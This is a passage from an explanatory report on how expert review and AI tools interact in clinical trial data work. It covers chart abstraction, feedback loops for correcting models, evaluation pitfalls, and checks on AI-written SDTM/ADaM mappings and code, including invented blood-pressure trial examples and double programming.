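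Whether AI or human staff are more accurate can change from one field of a clinical record to the next. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) examined stroke records on which non-expert staff and a Llama 3.3 model had disagreed. A panel of two senior physicians and four medical students decided who was right. In these disagreements, the AI was right every time about whether the patient had received a clot-dissolving drug, and 95% of the time about the stroke severity score. The AI and the staff were right equally often about stents placed inside the skull, but the staff were right 95% of the time about balloon treatment of arteries inside the skull. A reviewer who trusted the model on the balloon procedure because it had been right about the drug would have replaced nearly all of the staff's correct answers in those disagreements with wrong ones.

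The panel's results suggest that the choice of reviewer also matters. The senior physicians agreed with the panel's consensus at least 95% of the time on every field, while one junior student agreed with it on only half of the disputed balloon procedures. The physicians' scores are probably somewhat too high, because panel members helped form the consensus they were scored against.

The effect of AI was also uneven in prescreening. Parikh reports that AI raised accuracy on tumour biomarkers from 81% to 91%, but lowered it on performance status, a rating of how well a patient manages daily life. Staff who used the AI did worse than staff who didn't when it was badly wrong, and worse than the AI would have done alone when it was right but they doubted it. Accuracy still rose by five points overall, and a sponsor who looked at results for each field could try to keep the gain by dropping AI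 help only where it lowered accuracy.

Reviewers might learn where to trust the AI if they were told the correct answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had given participants this feedback. The typical participant worked through 30 items in one session, without practice or feedback. In studies with feedback, human–AI combinations tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and in studies without it slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with g at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that offered it may have differed in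 other ways, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments to test its effect.

Clinical data reviewers get only some of this feedback. When they query a value, they eventually learn from the site's reply whether it was wrong, but they usually hear nothing after accepting a clean-looking value or a plausible MedDRA term. They can therefore learn more easily about the AI's false alarms than about its omissions.

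A reviewer who reads only the AI's output also has nothing to correct when the AI leaves something out. Missed items were the most common error in both of Gartlehner's processes. Alternatively, the expert and the AI can work separately and then merge their results. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, tried this at a hospital tumour board that looks for trials suited to individual cancer patients. For 27 cases between February and July 2026, clinicians and a system called TrialGPT 2.0 each listed candidate trials from the same patient information, and the board chose from both lists. Trials that TrialGPT had found and the routine search had missed made up 69% of the final recommendations, and the number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose by 91%. The study measured success by the board's own choices, so these figures reflect useful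 additions rather than accuracy. Clinicians also still have to do their whole search, which reduces or eliminates the time savings that usually justify AI drafting.

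## Whether feeding expert corrections back improves the AI

An expert's correction or approval doesn't change the AI by itself. A language model's training normally ends before anyone uses it, and its output then depends on that training and on the text the software sends with each request. If a coder replaces "Orthostatic hypotension" with "Dizziness postural" and nobody retrains the model with that correction or includes it in later requests, the model will probably propose the same wrong term for the next lightheaded patient, however many times coders have corrected it.

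Some companies choose not to feed corrections back into their models. *Structuring GDPR-compliant private networks* (Ellsworth, Groizard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Flatiron Health, which turns cancer patients' records into research data, uses language models on European records. Experts check what the models extract, but the models don't change, and the patient data are never used to develop later models. This protects privacy, but it also means that checking a record improves only that record. A vendor who claims that a system learns from its reviewers should therefore be able to explain how corrections affect later output.

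### How a correction can reach later output

The easiest way to feed a correction back is to rewrite the prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with each item. If the coder explains that nobody measured the patient's blood pressure, someone can add a sentence telling the model to choose a blood-pressure term only if the form reports a measurement. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes such a process at the drug companies Bayer and Roche, which used language models to extract data from old study reports. Each value came with the passage, page number and section it was taken from, so curators could see where the model had gone wrong. Some instructions had been too vague, for example about how much detail to give on blood tests, and domain experts helped rewrite them. Other errors arose because the software had cut off the title page, which named the test facility, and rewording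 the prompt couldn't fix those. A new instruction can also change answers that were already right, and an expert who checks only the corrected item won't notice.

A correction can also become a rule in ordinary program code, with the expert specifying a wording pattern and what should happen when it occurs. *SemEHR*, a search system for clinical notes, uses feedback to create rules that remove unwanted results based on their wording or the surrounding text. In *Development of a text mining algorithm for identifying adverse drug reactions*, the developers fixed problems in an earlier version partly by adding trigger words. Rules are predictable, but they miss wordings that nobody thought of and apply where they shouldn't. For example, a rule that codes "giddy in the mornings" as "Dizziness postural" is correct for a patient who gets out of bed too fast, but not for one whose giddiness follows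 her morning tablet.

Writing rules also takes more work for some variables than for others. Kempf, Priou and colleagues, in *Combining rules and machine learning to improve sustainability and explicability*, compared rules with machine learning on 289 pathology reports from Paris hospitals. The two methods' performance differed by no more than 5%, except in precision for tumour size. But doctors' phrasing differed from what the rule writers expected from theoretical knowledge, and the rule writers only slowly discovered how varied the reports were.

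Alternatively, the software can store the original wording of each corrected item with the expert's answer, then add a few of the most similar examples to the model's prompt for each new item. This fails when similar wording has a different meaning, or when a stored answer is wrong, because the model may copy the error until someone deletes it. *ALLabel* (2025) tested a way to choose which examples experts should label, favouring items that were varied, representative or uncertain. On three datasets from specialised fields, none of them from clinical trials, labelling 5% to 10% of the data this way worked about as well as labelling all of it.

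Retraining changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by continuing its training on corrected items. In *Dataset from a human-in-the-loop approach to identify functionally important protein residues*, the current best model marked up ten new articles at a time, people corrected the marks, and the results went into the training data for the next model. Retraining can pick up patterns that nobody could put into a rule. But it usually needs many examples, and engineers can't easily trace a new mistake to the correction that caused it or remove that correction's influence.

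Experts rarely have time to label everything, so retraining is often combined with active learning, in which the system selects the items for experts to label. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, one of the most common methods is uncertainty sampling, which selects the items with the least certain predictions. Another, query by committee, selects those for which the predictions of several models differ most. If a coder can check 500 of 10,000 adverse events, uncertainty sampling might select the 500 whose two highest-scoring terms have the closest scores.

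An expert who reviews only low-confidence cases never sees the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* describes a partial remedy in Canadian injury surveillance. Low-confidence cases go to manual review and inform retraining, and staff can also check a random selection of coded cases. The random selection can reveal confident errors and gives a fair estimate of the error rate, which cases chosen for their difficulty can't provide.

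### What researchers have measured

*Privacy-preserving error analysis loop For ML-based extraction of oncology EHR data* (Groizard, Dolezalova and Kushnir, 2025) describes a Flatiron dashboard that shows model output beside answers curated by experts. Clinical experts and data scientists sort the errors into categories, which guide changes to the models. Flatiron reports that performance improved by 10% to 15% and that feedback arrived in days instead of weeks. Its summary of the work omits the performance measure, the number of records, and whether the gain is in percentage points. It also omits whether the team tested the changed models on records it hadn't used to find the errors, so the figure is more a company claim than a measurement others can use.

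The categories of error may be the most useful product of expert review. Diagnostics World News (2025) reports that a Flatiron language model for detecting cancer progression performed worse on endometrial cancer, melanoma and the most common form of liver cancer. Clinical and technical experts found that it had trouble distinguishing the diagnostic work-up of advanced disease from early progression. Engineers can write an instruction about that distinction, but they can't see from a lower accuracy score for melanoma what needs fixing.

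The clearest before-and-after numbers come from a task close to coding drug names in a trial. In *Evaluation of large language models for antimicrobial classification*, Vo, Dahal and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 7,239 medication entries from prescription records and asked them to classify each as an antibiotic, antifungal, antiviral or none of these. Three pharmacy students, supervised by pharmacists, had determined the correct answers. The researchers then gave each chatbot the correct answers for a random 20% of its errors and had it classify the whole list again.

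All four chatbots improved, but their scores included the entries whose answers they had just received. Copying those answers alone would have cut a chatbot's errors by 20%. The last column of the table removes this effect, assuming that each chatbot copied every answer it received.

| Chatbot (mid-2025) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reduction in errors | Reduction among errors not shown (calculated) |
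|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.7% | 99.6% | 69% | about 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 33% | about 17% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 75.4% | 81.0% | 23% | about 4% |
| Copilot (GPT-4o) | 74.7% | 79.7% | 20% | about 0% |

Copilot improved only as much as it would have by copying the answers it was given. Gemini improved much more, and it corrected methenamine, for example, without having been shown the answer. But the second prompt also told the chatbots to double-check their work and to watch for brand names, combination drugs and other common traps. No comparison group received this advice without the answers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the corrections. The chatbots also received the corrections only within the conversation, so a new conversation would start without them.

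*EVISTREAMS* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detailed field definitions improve data extraction from published papers. On its platform, an expert describes each field, runs the system on three to five pilot papers, and uses the results to refine the field's hints, rules and examples. For instance, one rule is to extract the number of participants analysed instead of the number enrolled. The paper compared full definitions with bare descriptions across four sets of studies and three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

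Full definitions scored higher in 40 of 51 comparisons. The mean gain in F1 was 0.049 but the median only 0.014, because one form, on diagnostic tests for oral cancer, accounts for much of the mean. Without that form, the mean gain was 0.023. Claude's F1 on it fell from 0.724 to 0.247 when the hints, rules and examples were removed. Kosuri and colleagues call the definitions the largest influence on quality, but the gap between the best and worst model reached almost 0.05 on two of the four sets, so for an ordinary form the choice of model may matter as much. The comparison also can't separate the experts' contribution from the software's, since a language model drafts the hints and rules and experts then edit them.

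An open-source system that uses GPT-4o to extract trial data for systematic reviews improved from 84.4% to 96.3% accuracy on ten psoriasis trials after its developers changed the method. Expert corrections played no direct part in the change, although the gain resembles the result of a successful feedback loop. The model had originally extracted all variables at once. To deal with oversights, the developers had it extract four at a time and look again for any it had reported as missing. On the trials used to develop the system, the same change cut accuracy from about 72% to 55%, and the model now supplied a value for nearly every variable that the human reviewers had left blank. The psoriasis trials had few missing values, so this fault hardly showed there.

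AI accuracy on clinical notes has sometimes improved without expert involvement. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Radiation Oncology Symptom Extraction* (2024), one language model revised the prompt for another over several rounds, and average accuracy on notes about a single symptom rose from 0.51 to 0.71. A company that credits its experts with a similar rise would have to show that automatic refinement couldn't have achieved it.

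Small differences may also be due to chance. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ran the same prompts in three separate sessions on 36 studies of sepsis treatment. Each model's average consistency between sessions was 76% to 91% for background details and 45% to 66% for outcomes. The models were ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, and newer ones may be more consistent. But if a third of a system's answers can change between identical runs, comparing one run before a correction with one run after it can't show what effect the correction had.

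### Tuning the system on the items used to score it

Revising a prompt until it does well on 100 notes partly fits it to those notes. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on behavioural health notes, therefore tells developers to test refinements on a separate development set, never on the final evaluation set. Many studies don't keep the two apart. Kosuri and colleagues took their pilot papers from the same reviews they later scored, and they acknowledge that the benefit on a new review without such piloting is untested. In *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, the researchers refined prompts until the output completely matched their own manual results or they ran out of ways to improve it, so high agreement would partly be a result of that stopping rule.

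A weaker form of the problem arises even with two sets of data. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, the researchers based each revision of the wording only on errors in a tuning set. But they also scored a separate validation set in every cycle and stopped once the scores were satisfactory, so the validation results affected which wording was final.

A further problem with the skin-reaction study by Lu and colleagues is that F1 was bound to rise in each of its ten rounds of prompt refinement. An analyst, with input from a domain expert, revised the prompt and scored it on 100 labelled notes with four models. A revision counted as a round only if it raised F1 for every model, and the number of revisions tried is unknown.

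Some of these successes could be luck. A pointless change of wording might raise or lower a model's score with about equal probability. If the four scores moved independently, all four would rise about one time in sixteen. They probably move together, since the models read the same notes, which makes a lucky rise in all four more likely. If about a third of the notes described a reaction, finding a single extra case would raise recall by three percentage points. Requiring every model to improve protects against a prompt that suits only one model, but not against a prompt that suits only these 100 notes. Lu and colleagues call the 100 patients' notes behind their AI-only result a holdout, but don't make clear whether these differ from the notes used for refinement.

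The GPT-4o extraction system was about 72% accurate on trials from its development set and 61.6% accurate on five trials from a later search for the same review. This gives some idea of how far accuracy can fall on new material, but five trials are very few, and they may have been harder.

A score can also rise because someone corrected the reference answers. For *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, researchers checked the errors report by report and found that some reference answers were wrong. Correcting them raised overall accuracy to 88%. Kosuri and colleagues examined 1,003 discrepancies from their weaker results and attributed 68% to the reference answers, unstated conventions, ambiguous fields or the scoring, and 30% to the models. Correcting faulty reference answers is good practice, but a fair comparison has to score the old and new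 systems against the same set.

### Comparing a frozen system with an updated one

To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would need two copies of the same system. They would freeze one, including its model version, prompts, rules and stored examples, and update the other with the corrections experts make in their daily work. Both copies would then process a batch of items that nobody had used for tuning, and experts would decide the right answers before seeing any output. After scoring, researchers would give the updated copy more corrections and compare the two again on a new batch. Several rounds would show whether the gain grows, levels off or disappears.

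If the researchers score the same items with both copies, they can count the answers that changed. In this invented example, the copies code 1,000 adverse events.

| | Updated copy right | Updated copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy right | 880 | 20 |
| Frozen copy wrong | 50 | 50 |

The feedback fixes 50 of the 1,000 answers and breaks 20, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. Only the 70 changed answers contribute to the uncertainty, and the 95% margin is approximately 1.96 × √(50 + 20), or 16 answers. The true gain is therefore probably between 1.4 and 4.6 percentage points. An update that fixed 90 answers and broke 60 would raise accuracy by the same amount, but reviewers would see three times as many new errors, some in kinds of event where they had learned to trust the AI. Running the frozen copy twice would show how many answers change without an update.

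No published study in clinical data management appears to have run this test. Vo and colleagues came closest to the paired comparison, but they used only one round of feedback and no unseen items. The protein researchers reshuffled their data in every round of retraining, which made the successive scores impossible to compare, so they built a final independent test set. *An End-to-End Natural Language Processing Application*, which is about predicting the coding complexity of medical cases, proposes retraining with coders' feedback as future work. Long, Ballard and colleagues (2026), in *A new AI assisted approach aligns data standards and accelerates interoperability*, had experts audit more than 42,000 data element definitions that GPT-4 had drafted. They expect matching to improve as the collection grows, but they report no comparison of an earlier version with a later one.

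### Why the gains level off or disappear

Early corrections usually address the most common mistakes. If a coding tool makes 300 errors and one misunderstanding causes 90 of them, adding one sentence to the prompt may prevent most of those 90. The last 50 errors may have 50 different causes, so each fix helps very little and still risks causing a new mistake elsewhere.

Two studies outside clinical data show this levelling off. In *MolQuery*, which used active learning to predict whether chemists could make certain fats, accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.72 by the third batch of expert labels and stayed flat for the last two. *SpatialFinder* reports that most of the improvement in choosing regions of tissue images came in the first 5 to 20 minutes of a pathologist's labelling. Text from trials may need more or less labelling, but a team can find out how much by plotting accuracy on unseen items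 against the hours its experts have spent.

Disagreement between experts limits how much feedback can improve the AI. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, a systematic review, found only one study that compared coders, in which two of them chose different terms for 12% of events. Experts judged 8% of the coding medically inaccurate. A system that copied the first coder perfectly would agree with the second on only 88% of events, and if both coders sent it corrections, some would cancel out. In *A comparative study of zero-shot inference with large language models*, some of GPT-4's errors on breast cancer reports involved the same ambiguous points on which the human annotators had disagreed. Experts can address this by agreeing on a convention first. *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records* allows for this by letting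 the team revise the annotators' guidelines as well as the system between rounds.

Better labels may make active learning more effective. *Machine learning to optimize literature screening in medical guideline development* simulated active learning on 14 clinical questions and calculated how much reading it would save while still finding 95% of the relevant papers. The average saving was 50% with labels from clinicians, 69% after an experienced methodologist had checked them, and 75% with the final decisions based on full texts. The same labels both trained the system and defined which papers counted as relevant, so these figures partly reflect a change in which papers the system had to find. Careful labels are probably also easier to predict.

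Gains from corrections can also disappear when the underlying model changes. A prompt refined around the habits of one model may be unnecessary or harmful with the next, and retraining done on the old model doesn't carry over. Corrections are easier to reuse if the company also keeps them as plain data, with the original wording, the right answer and the reason. A new model may also raise accuracy more than the corrections did. Switching the GPT-4o extraction system to OpenAI's later model o3, with the same prompts, raised accuracy on the five new trials from 61.6% to 75.3%. A company that adds corrections and changes models in the same month can't tell which one helped. It can check for losses by rerunning a fixed set of items that the old version got right, as long as nobody uses those items for tuning.

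### When careless approvals become training labels

Many feedback loops store every reviewed output as a correct answer, including those the reviewer accepted unchanged. The database doesn't show whether the reviewer read an output carefully or approved it out of habit. In *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, for example, ophthalmologists refine AI-drafted marks on retinal images, and the refined drafts become training data, so a wrong mark that an ophthalmologist leaves in place would also become a label.

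Wrong terms that reviewers miss can do more harm in retraining than the average error rate suggests, because AI errors tend to cluster. In the earlier example of 10,000 coded events, full review left 60 wrong terms, so 99.4% of the stored labels would be right. But suppose 80 of the events are reports of lightheadedness on standing, the AI codes all of them as "Orthostatic hypotension", and the coder corrects 30 and misses 50. For this kind of event, the wrong label outnumbers the right one, and retraining will strengthen the mistake. The updated system may propose the wrong term with more confidence, which makes the next coder less likely to question it and active learning less likely to select it. If the company also measures accuracy by how often reviewers approve the AI's terms, the recorded error rate will fall as reviewers become less careful.

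The speed of review gives some idea of the risk. Long and colleagues report that an expert could audit more than 4,000 data elements a week at peak and about 1,500 on average. In a 40-hour week, that is about 36 seconds per element at peak and just over a minute and a half on average, and each element has several fields. The experts left 94% of fields unedited. Most of those fields came from established coding systems and may well have been right, but the 94% figure doesn't show how many errors the experts missed.

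*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors* describes a more selective loop in an online pharmacy. When a technician rejected or heavily edited a suggestion, the system queued the prescription for staff, who looked for the cause with quality specialists before anyone updated the training data. This review keeps hasty edits from becoming training labels. A suggestion that the technician had wrongly accepted reached the queue only if it later led to a near miss. To find the others, someone has to recheck a random sample of approved outputs, without seeing the first reviewer's decision, before the approvals are used for training.

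## Checking AI-written data mappings and program code

A wrong line in a mapping or program corrupts every row it processes, whereas a wrong MedDRA term affects only one. Fixing the line and rerunning the program corrects all of those rows. A reviewer may find a mistake that affects thousands of rows by tracing one well-chosen patient's data from the form to the analysis dataset.

Wrong code can also run without error messages, fill every column with the right type of value and produce a tidy table. Statistical programmers in drug companies mostly use a language called SAS. Xia and Du (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Framework for ADaM Standardization*, warn that a misplaced comment mark can silently turn working code into part of a comment, so that SAS skips it.

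### A baseline from the wrong visit

In the invented blood-pressure trial, the statistician wants to know how much each patient's blood pressure changed from baseline after 12 weeks. The statistical analysis plan, which fixes the analyses in advance, defines baseline as the last measurement before the first tablet. This trial has two screening visits, so patients take their first tablet at visit 3, just after a nurse measures their blood pressure. The baseline should therefore come from visit 3, but an AI system drafts a program that takes it from visit 2, because treatment began at visit 2 in the company's earlier trials.

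| Mean systolic pressure (mmHg) | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Visit 2 (second screening) | 158 | 158 |
| Visit 3 (before the first tablet) | 152 | 152 |
| Week 12 | 140 | 148 |
| Change from visit 3 (correct) | −12 | −4 |
| Change from visit 2 (as programmed) | −18 | −10 |

Both groups seem to improve by 6 mmHg more than they did. The difference between them is still 8 mmHg, so the main comparison is still correct, but a count of patients whose pressure fell by at least 10 mmHg would probably be too high. The same line could do more harm in a trial with a different schedule. If visit 2 came two weeks after the first tablet, when the averages had fallen to 145 on the drug and 151 on placebo, the changes would be −5 and −3, and the drug's apparent benefit would shrink from 8 mmHg to 2 mmHg.

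Language models may be particularly weak at questions about timing. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a model tested on hospital charts rather than code had a mean accuracy of 96.1% on questions that flagged a medication or event and 62.0% on questions about when events happened.

### How accurate the drafts are

*Automated mapping of electronic data capture fields to SDTM* explains that programmers ordinarily read the annotated trial form and write scripts to convert its data, a process that is laborious and often can't be repeated for the next trial. The best measurements of AI mapping come from a related task, converting hospital and research data to FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records.

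In *Enabling interoperability across disparate health data sources using Large Language Models*, Ozonze, Okonor and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to match 287 fields from four research data formats to FHIR. Each model mapped every field three times, and 314 of the 2,583 matches (12%) were errors when compared with a published reference mapping. The counts work out to error rates of 19% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 8% for DeepSeek, though the difference between the models was not statistically significant in the paper's test.

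| Pattern | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing related concepts | 42% | The date of a procedure goes to the field for the end of the period it took |
| Wrong level of the target's structure | 28% | The identifier of the person who did a procedure goes to the field for the procedure's own identifier |
| Names too general to interpret | 18% | "Code" could refer to a condition, a type of visit or a procedure |
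| Different names for the same thing | 12% | Three differently named fields all refer to when the patient was born |

The models were the chat versions of early 2025 and had only the field names, without definitions or data. The prompt also required them to match each target field to one source field, although the reference mapping often sends several source fields to the same target. So 12% is a poor guide to how often a current model with full documentation would err on SDTM. The patterns of error are more likely to carry over. The largest group of errors resembles the baseline mistake, in which the program uses a real measurement of the right kind from the wrong time.

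More documentation reduces mapping errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data*, Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa (2026) gave models descriptions of 65 hospital data fields and of the FHIR standard. At best, GPT-4o mapped 80.6% of the fields correctly and Llama 3.3 mapped 69.5%. Without the original tables and their descriptions, accuracy fell to 73–77% for GPT-4o and 54–58% for Llama. The scoring was lenient because the models proposed three destinations for each field and only one had to be acceptable, so a programmer would still have had to identify it. With full documentation, most errors were in choosing the final attribute, which distinguishes, for example, the start of a hospital stay from its end.

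Figures for SDTM itself mostly come from companies describing their own tools, often at PharmaSUG and PHUSE, two conferences for statistical programmers. Jagadeesan's *Elevating transparency in data standardization* reports 92% accuracy for an AI-assisted pipeline against 85% for manual mapping, with mapping 38% faster. The paper gives neither the number of mappings nor the reference standard. The missing reference standard matters especially for the manual figure, because mappings are normally checked against a mapping that people made. Saama, a software vendor, claims that in pilot use its product generated 75% of mappings automatically and that about 70% of those were accurate. By those figures, the software got about half of all the mappings right.

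Claims about time are weaker still. Saama advertises a 50% to 70% reduction in the time needed for specifications and code. Xia and Du, who work at Merck, estimate that their framework cuts the time to prepare a first draft by 60% to 70%, but they report no timed comparison. Attri and Becker (2026), who work for SAS Institute, the maker of the SAS software, say in *Friction to Flow* that AI can compress months of work into days or hours for standard datasets. They describe a prototype but don't measure the time saved. None of these figures shows how long an expert needs to find the remaining errors, which could cancel out the time saved on drafting.

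The accuracy of AI-written code depends heavily on the task. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, gives a range of 32% to 93% for statistical code. Models were nearly perfect on simple descriptive statistics but made notable errors in procedures such as Cox regression, a standard method for analysing the time until an event. *Real-World Data Large Language Model Assistive SQL Coding System* (2026) tested AI-written database queries on 40 questions. Its percentages imply that 33 answers were right at the first attempt and 39 within two attempts. A real trial has no answer key, so a second attempt helps only if someone notices that the first was wrong.

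### What conformance rules catch

Once a program has produced a dataset, software can check it against the standard's rules. CDISC offers a free tool, the CDISC Open Rules Engine (CORE), and Pinnacle 21 is a common commercial alternative. The checks include required columns, data types, permitted terms and agreement between related columns. They reliably catch a severity grade written as a synonym of the official term, or a haemoglobin result with a unit that doesn't belong to that test.

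A baseline taken from the wrong visit passes general rule checks because each patient has exactly one baseline, it is a genuine blood-pressure reading, and the change equals the later value minus the baseline. A general rule can't determine whether visit 2 or visit 3 is correct, because that depends only on this trial's analysis plan and schedule.

A format check may miss most errors in AI-written mappings, judging by a study of a related task. In *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, models assigned medical codes to the concepts in drug-safety study protocols. Of 477 mappings, 364 were wrong, but only 5 of the errors were malformed or non-existent codes. A stricter rule could also detect another 62 that came from a different coding system than the protocol used, bringing the total to 18% of the errors. Most of the rest, 268, were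 omissions of codes that experts had included.

Omissions are hard to find in a finished dataset because nothing in it shows what is missing. In an example from *AI-Augmented SDTM Review* (Patel, 2026), a form asks for the date of a patient's first episode of angioedema (swelling under the skin), but the date never reaches SDTM. The dataset may still satisfy every standard rule. A simple remedy is to list every field on the form and mark those that have no destination, as Attri and Becker's prototype does. This catches the missing date but not a date that the mapping sends to the wrong place.

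### Tests on synthetic data

Programmers can also test a mapping before the trial has any real data, by running it on invented patients. *Closing the Loop* (Belligoli, Weberpals and Flores Lopez, 2026) proposes a way to automate this. In the proposed design, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts the SDTM mapping, a generator creates synthetic records from it, and CORE checks them. The software groups rule violations by likely cause and returns them to the model, which must diagnose each one and make the smallest change that fixes it. The cycle ends when every rule passes, when it reaches a set number of rounds, or when the model classifies the remaining violations as expected. Failures that persist go to an expert. The paper describes the framework but gives no measured results.

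Belligoli and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't detect a variable that the mapping omits. The synthetic records come from the mapping, so the variable is missing from them too, and its rules never run. By the same reasoning, the design would miss a mapping that is wrong but consistent with the standard. The third way of ending the cycle also needs an expert's attention, because the model can classify its own mistake as a legitimate violation, the kind that companies explain in a guide for the regulator's reviewers.

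A test catches the wrong baseline if someone works out the right answer from the analysis plan beforehand. If an invented patient has readings of 160 at visit 2, 150 at visit 3 and 140 at week 12, the correct change is −10, measured from visit 3. The faulty program measures from visit 2 and gives −20. But if the patient had 150 at both early visits, the program would give −10 and pass. Test patients are therefore useful when a plausible wrong rule gives a different answer for them, as it might for a patient who missed visit 3 or had two readings that day. Belligoli and colleagues' generator includes awkward dates and gaps for this reason. If the same AI writes both the program and the expected answers, however, it may misread the plan the same way in both, and the test will pass.

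### Reading the specification

An expert who reads the specification can catch mistakes of meaning that no rule covers. For example, someone with the visit schedule open can easily see that "Baseline: systolic pressure at visit 2" is wrong. But reading the specification can't replace testing the code, because the expert will miss the error if the specification correctly says "last value before the first tablet" and only the code uses visit 2.

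The source of the specification also matters. Xia and Du's framework converts ADaM programs from other companies to Merck's format, using a GPT model followed by 13 automatic fixes for recurring errors. It then writes the specification, preferably by translating the code into plain language. In one case, the other company had left the rule for an enrolment date blank, so the framework took the rule from the code and marked the entry for review. This is a reasonable way to document old programs, but a specification derived from code will agree with the code even when both are wrong. The expert therefore also has to compare the specification with the analysis plan.

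Some decisions aren't in the source material. Xia and Du describe adverse events that another company might have stored as a separate record for each period, while Merck's standard requires one record for the whole event. If an investigator thought a patient's dizziness was related to the drug in the first week but not in the second, a language model can propose a rule for which judgement to record, but the statistician has to choose the rule. Xia and Du tried the framework on six datasets and report generally successful results from running the programs, but they give no accuracy figure.

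Experts may achieve more by settling a few such decisions before the AI starts than by correcting individual lines of its output afterwards. Li and Shen (2026), in *Practical Lessons in AI-Assisted Metadata Conversion*, found that AI mapping from raw data to SDTM was still too poor to rely on after several rounds of better instructions, but improved substantially once people specified which SDTM datasets each source dataset should feed. Li and Shen give no numbers, but their account of a tool that didn't work at first is useful.

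*From study design to executable code* describes a related approach for observational studies. A language model drafts a structured specification, researchers review it, and ordinary software, rather than AI, converts it to code by fixed rules. Unless the converter has a bug, the code will match what the researchers approved, so they can concentrate on checking the specification.

AI can also help experts compare datasets with study documents. Patel reports that manual review found 7 problems in SDTM data, while AI flagged 23, of which people confirmed 20. But the paper's categories add up to 25 flagged and 23 confirmed, so the totals are unreliable. The examples are also fabricated, and recall cannot be calculated without the true number of errors.

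In one example of an error that such a comparison can find, a patient had recorded the severity of her hives on only three days of a week, but the analysis plan required at least four for a weekly score. The score should have been missing, but the dataset contained a total of 9, which is an ordinary value. The AI's findings need checking too. In another example, the AI described a visit on day 96 as 39 days outside a window of day 57 plus or minus 7. The visit was 39 days after the target day but only 32 days after the window closed.

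### Why double programming depends on independence

Double programming can catch the wrong baseline even when every rule and test has passed. If the second programmer works from the analysis plan, their program will use visit 3 as the baseline, and thousands of values will differ between the two programs. But the method can detect a mistake only when the programs give different results, so they must be written independently.

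Suppose, for illustration, that two programs each get 5% of results wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of results. Two wrong programs will usually give different values, so suppose they agree one time in ten. Then 0.025% of results, or one in 4,000, pass with an error. If both programmers instead draft their code with the same AI model, and half of each program's errors also appear in the other with the same wrong value, about 2.5% of results pass with an error, a hundred times as many.

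| Out of 2,000 results (illustrative) | Errors independent | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Results on which the programs disagree | about 195 | about 99 |
| Wrong results on which they agree | 0.5 | about 50 |

The comparison also looks more reassuring in the bad case, because there are half as many disagreements. A manager might think AI had improved both programs, although each is still wrong 5% of the time.

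Ozonze and colleagues' results give some evidence that such shared errors happen in practice. When mapping data to OMOP, a research format, DeepSeek got 73% of fields right in all three runs and 82% right in at least one. It got the other 18% wrong every time, so a second run of the same model is a poor substitute for a second programmer. Errors probably clustered across models as well. Ten of the 287 fields accounted for 107 of the 314 errors, and no single model mapped a field often enough to produce that many alone. The tally isn't entirely clear, because some fields have more errors than the nine matches they should have had, and it doesn't show whether the models chose the same wrong target.

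Even two human programmers aren't fully independent. They will produce the same wrong result if they follow the same faulty specification or learned the same wrong habit. Attri and Becker suggest that AI could be either the first or the second programmer. This can work if the human programmer writes from the analysis plan and doesn't see the AI's code before the comparison. It works less well if an AI drafted the specification that both follow, or if the human asks the same model for help, because the two are then less independent. A different model may make different mistakes, but a company would have to measure how often the two models make the same ones.

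Double programming is expensive, and many companies want to reserve it for the most important results. Maripally's *From Automation to Audit-Readiness* recommends full double programming for the main efficacy and key safety results, peer review with automated tests for medium-risk output, and mostly automated checks for the rest. The paper does not measure how many errors this would let through. Companies also need to apply these risk categories to shared datasets, not only to tables. If a low-risk table and the main efficacy result use the same baseline column, the program that creates the column belongs in the highest-risk category.

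### Comparing the final tables

The last chance to catch an error comes when the tables are finished. Software can recount a table's figures from the dataset behind it, and Jagadeesan gives the example of a table that lists 120 adverse events for a treatment group when the dataset has 118. This check finds wrong filters, missing records and faulty grouping. It can't find an error in the dataset itself, because the recount would repeat it.

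Comparing tables can catch some of those errors. In the blood-pressure trial, the table of patients' baseline characteristics might give a mean pressure of 152 mmHg while the efficacy table gives a baseline of 158, and a careful statistician would ask why. But the baselines differ only if different programs calculated them. If both tables use the same ADaM dataset, both show 158, and the only remaining clue is that patients on placebo improved by a surprising 10 mmHg.

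Maripally mentions a stronger check for critical results, in which a statistician programs the table directly from the raw data. Because this bypasses the SDTM and ADaM datasets, it can expose an error that both programmers in double programming took from a shared specification or input. But it takes a lot of work, and the statistician can still misread the plan.

### Programmers who review AI-written code

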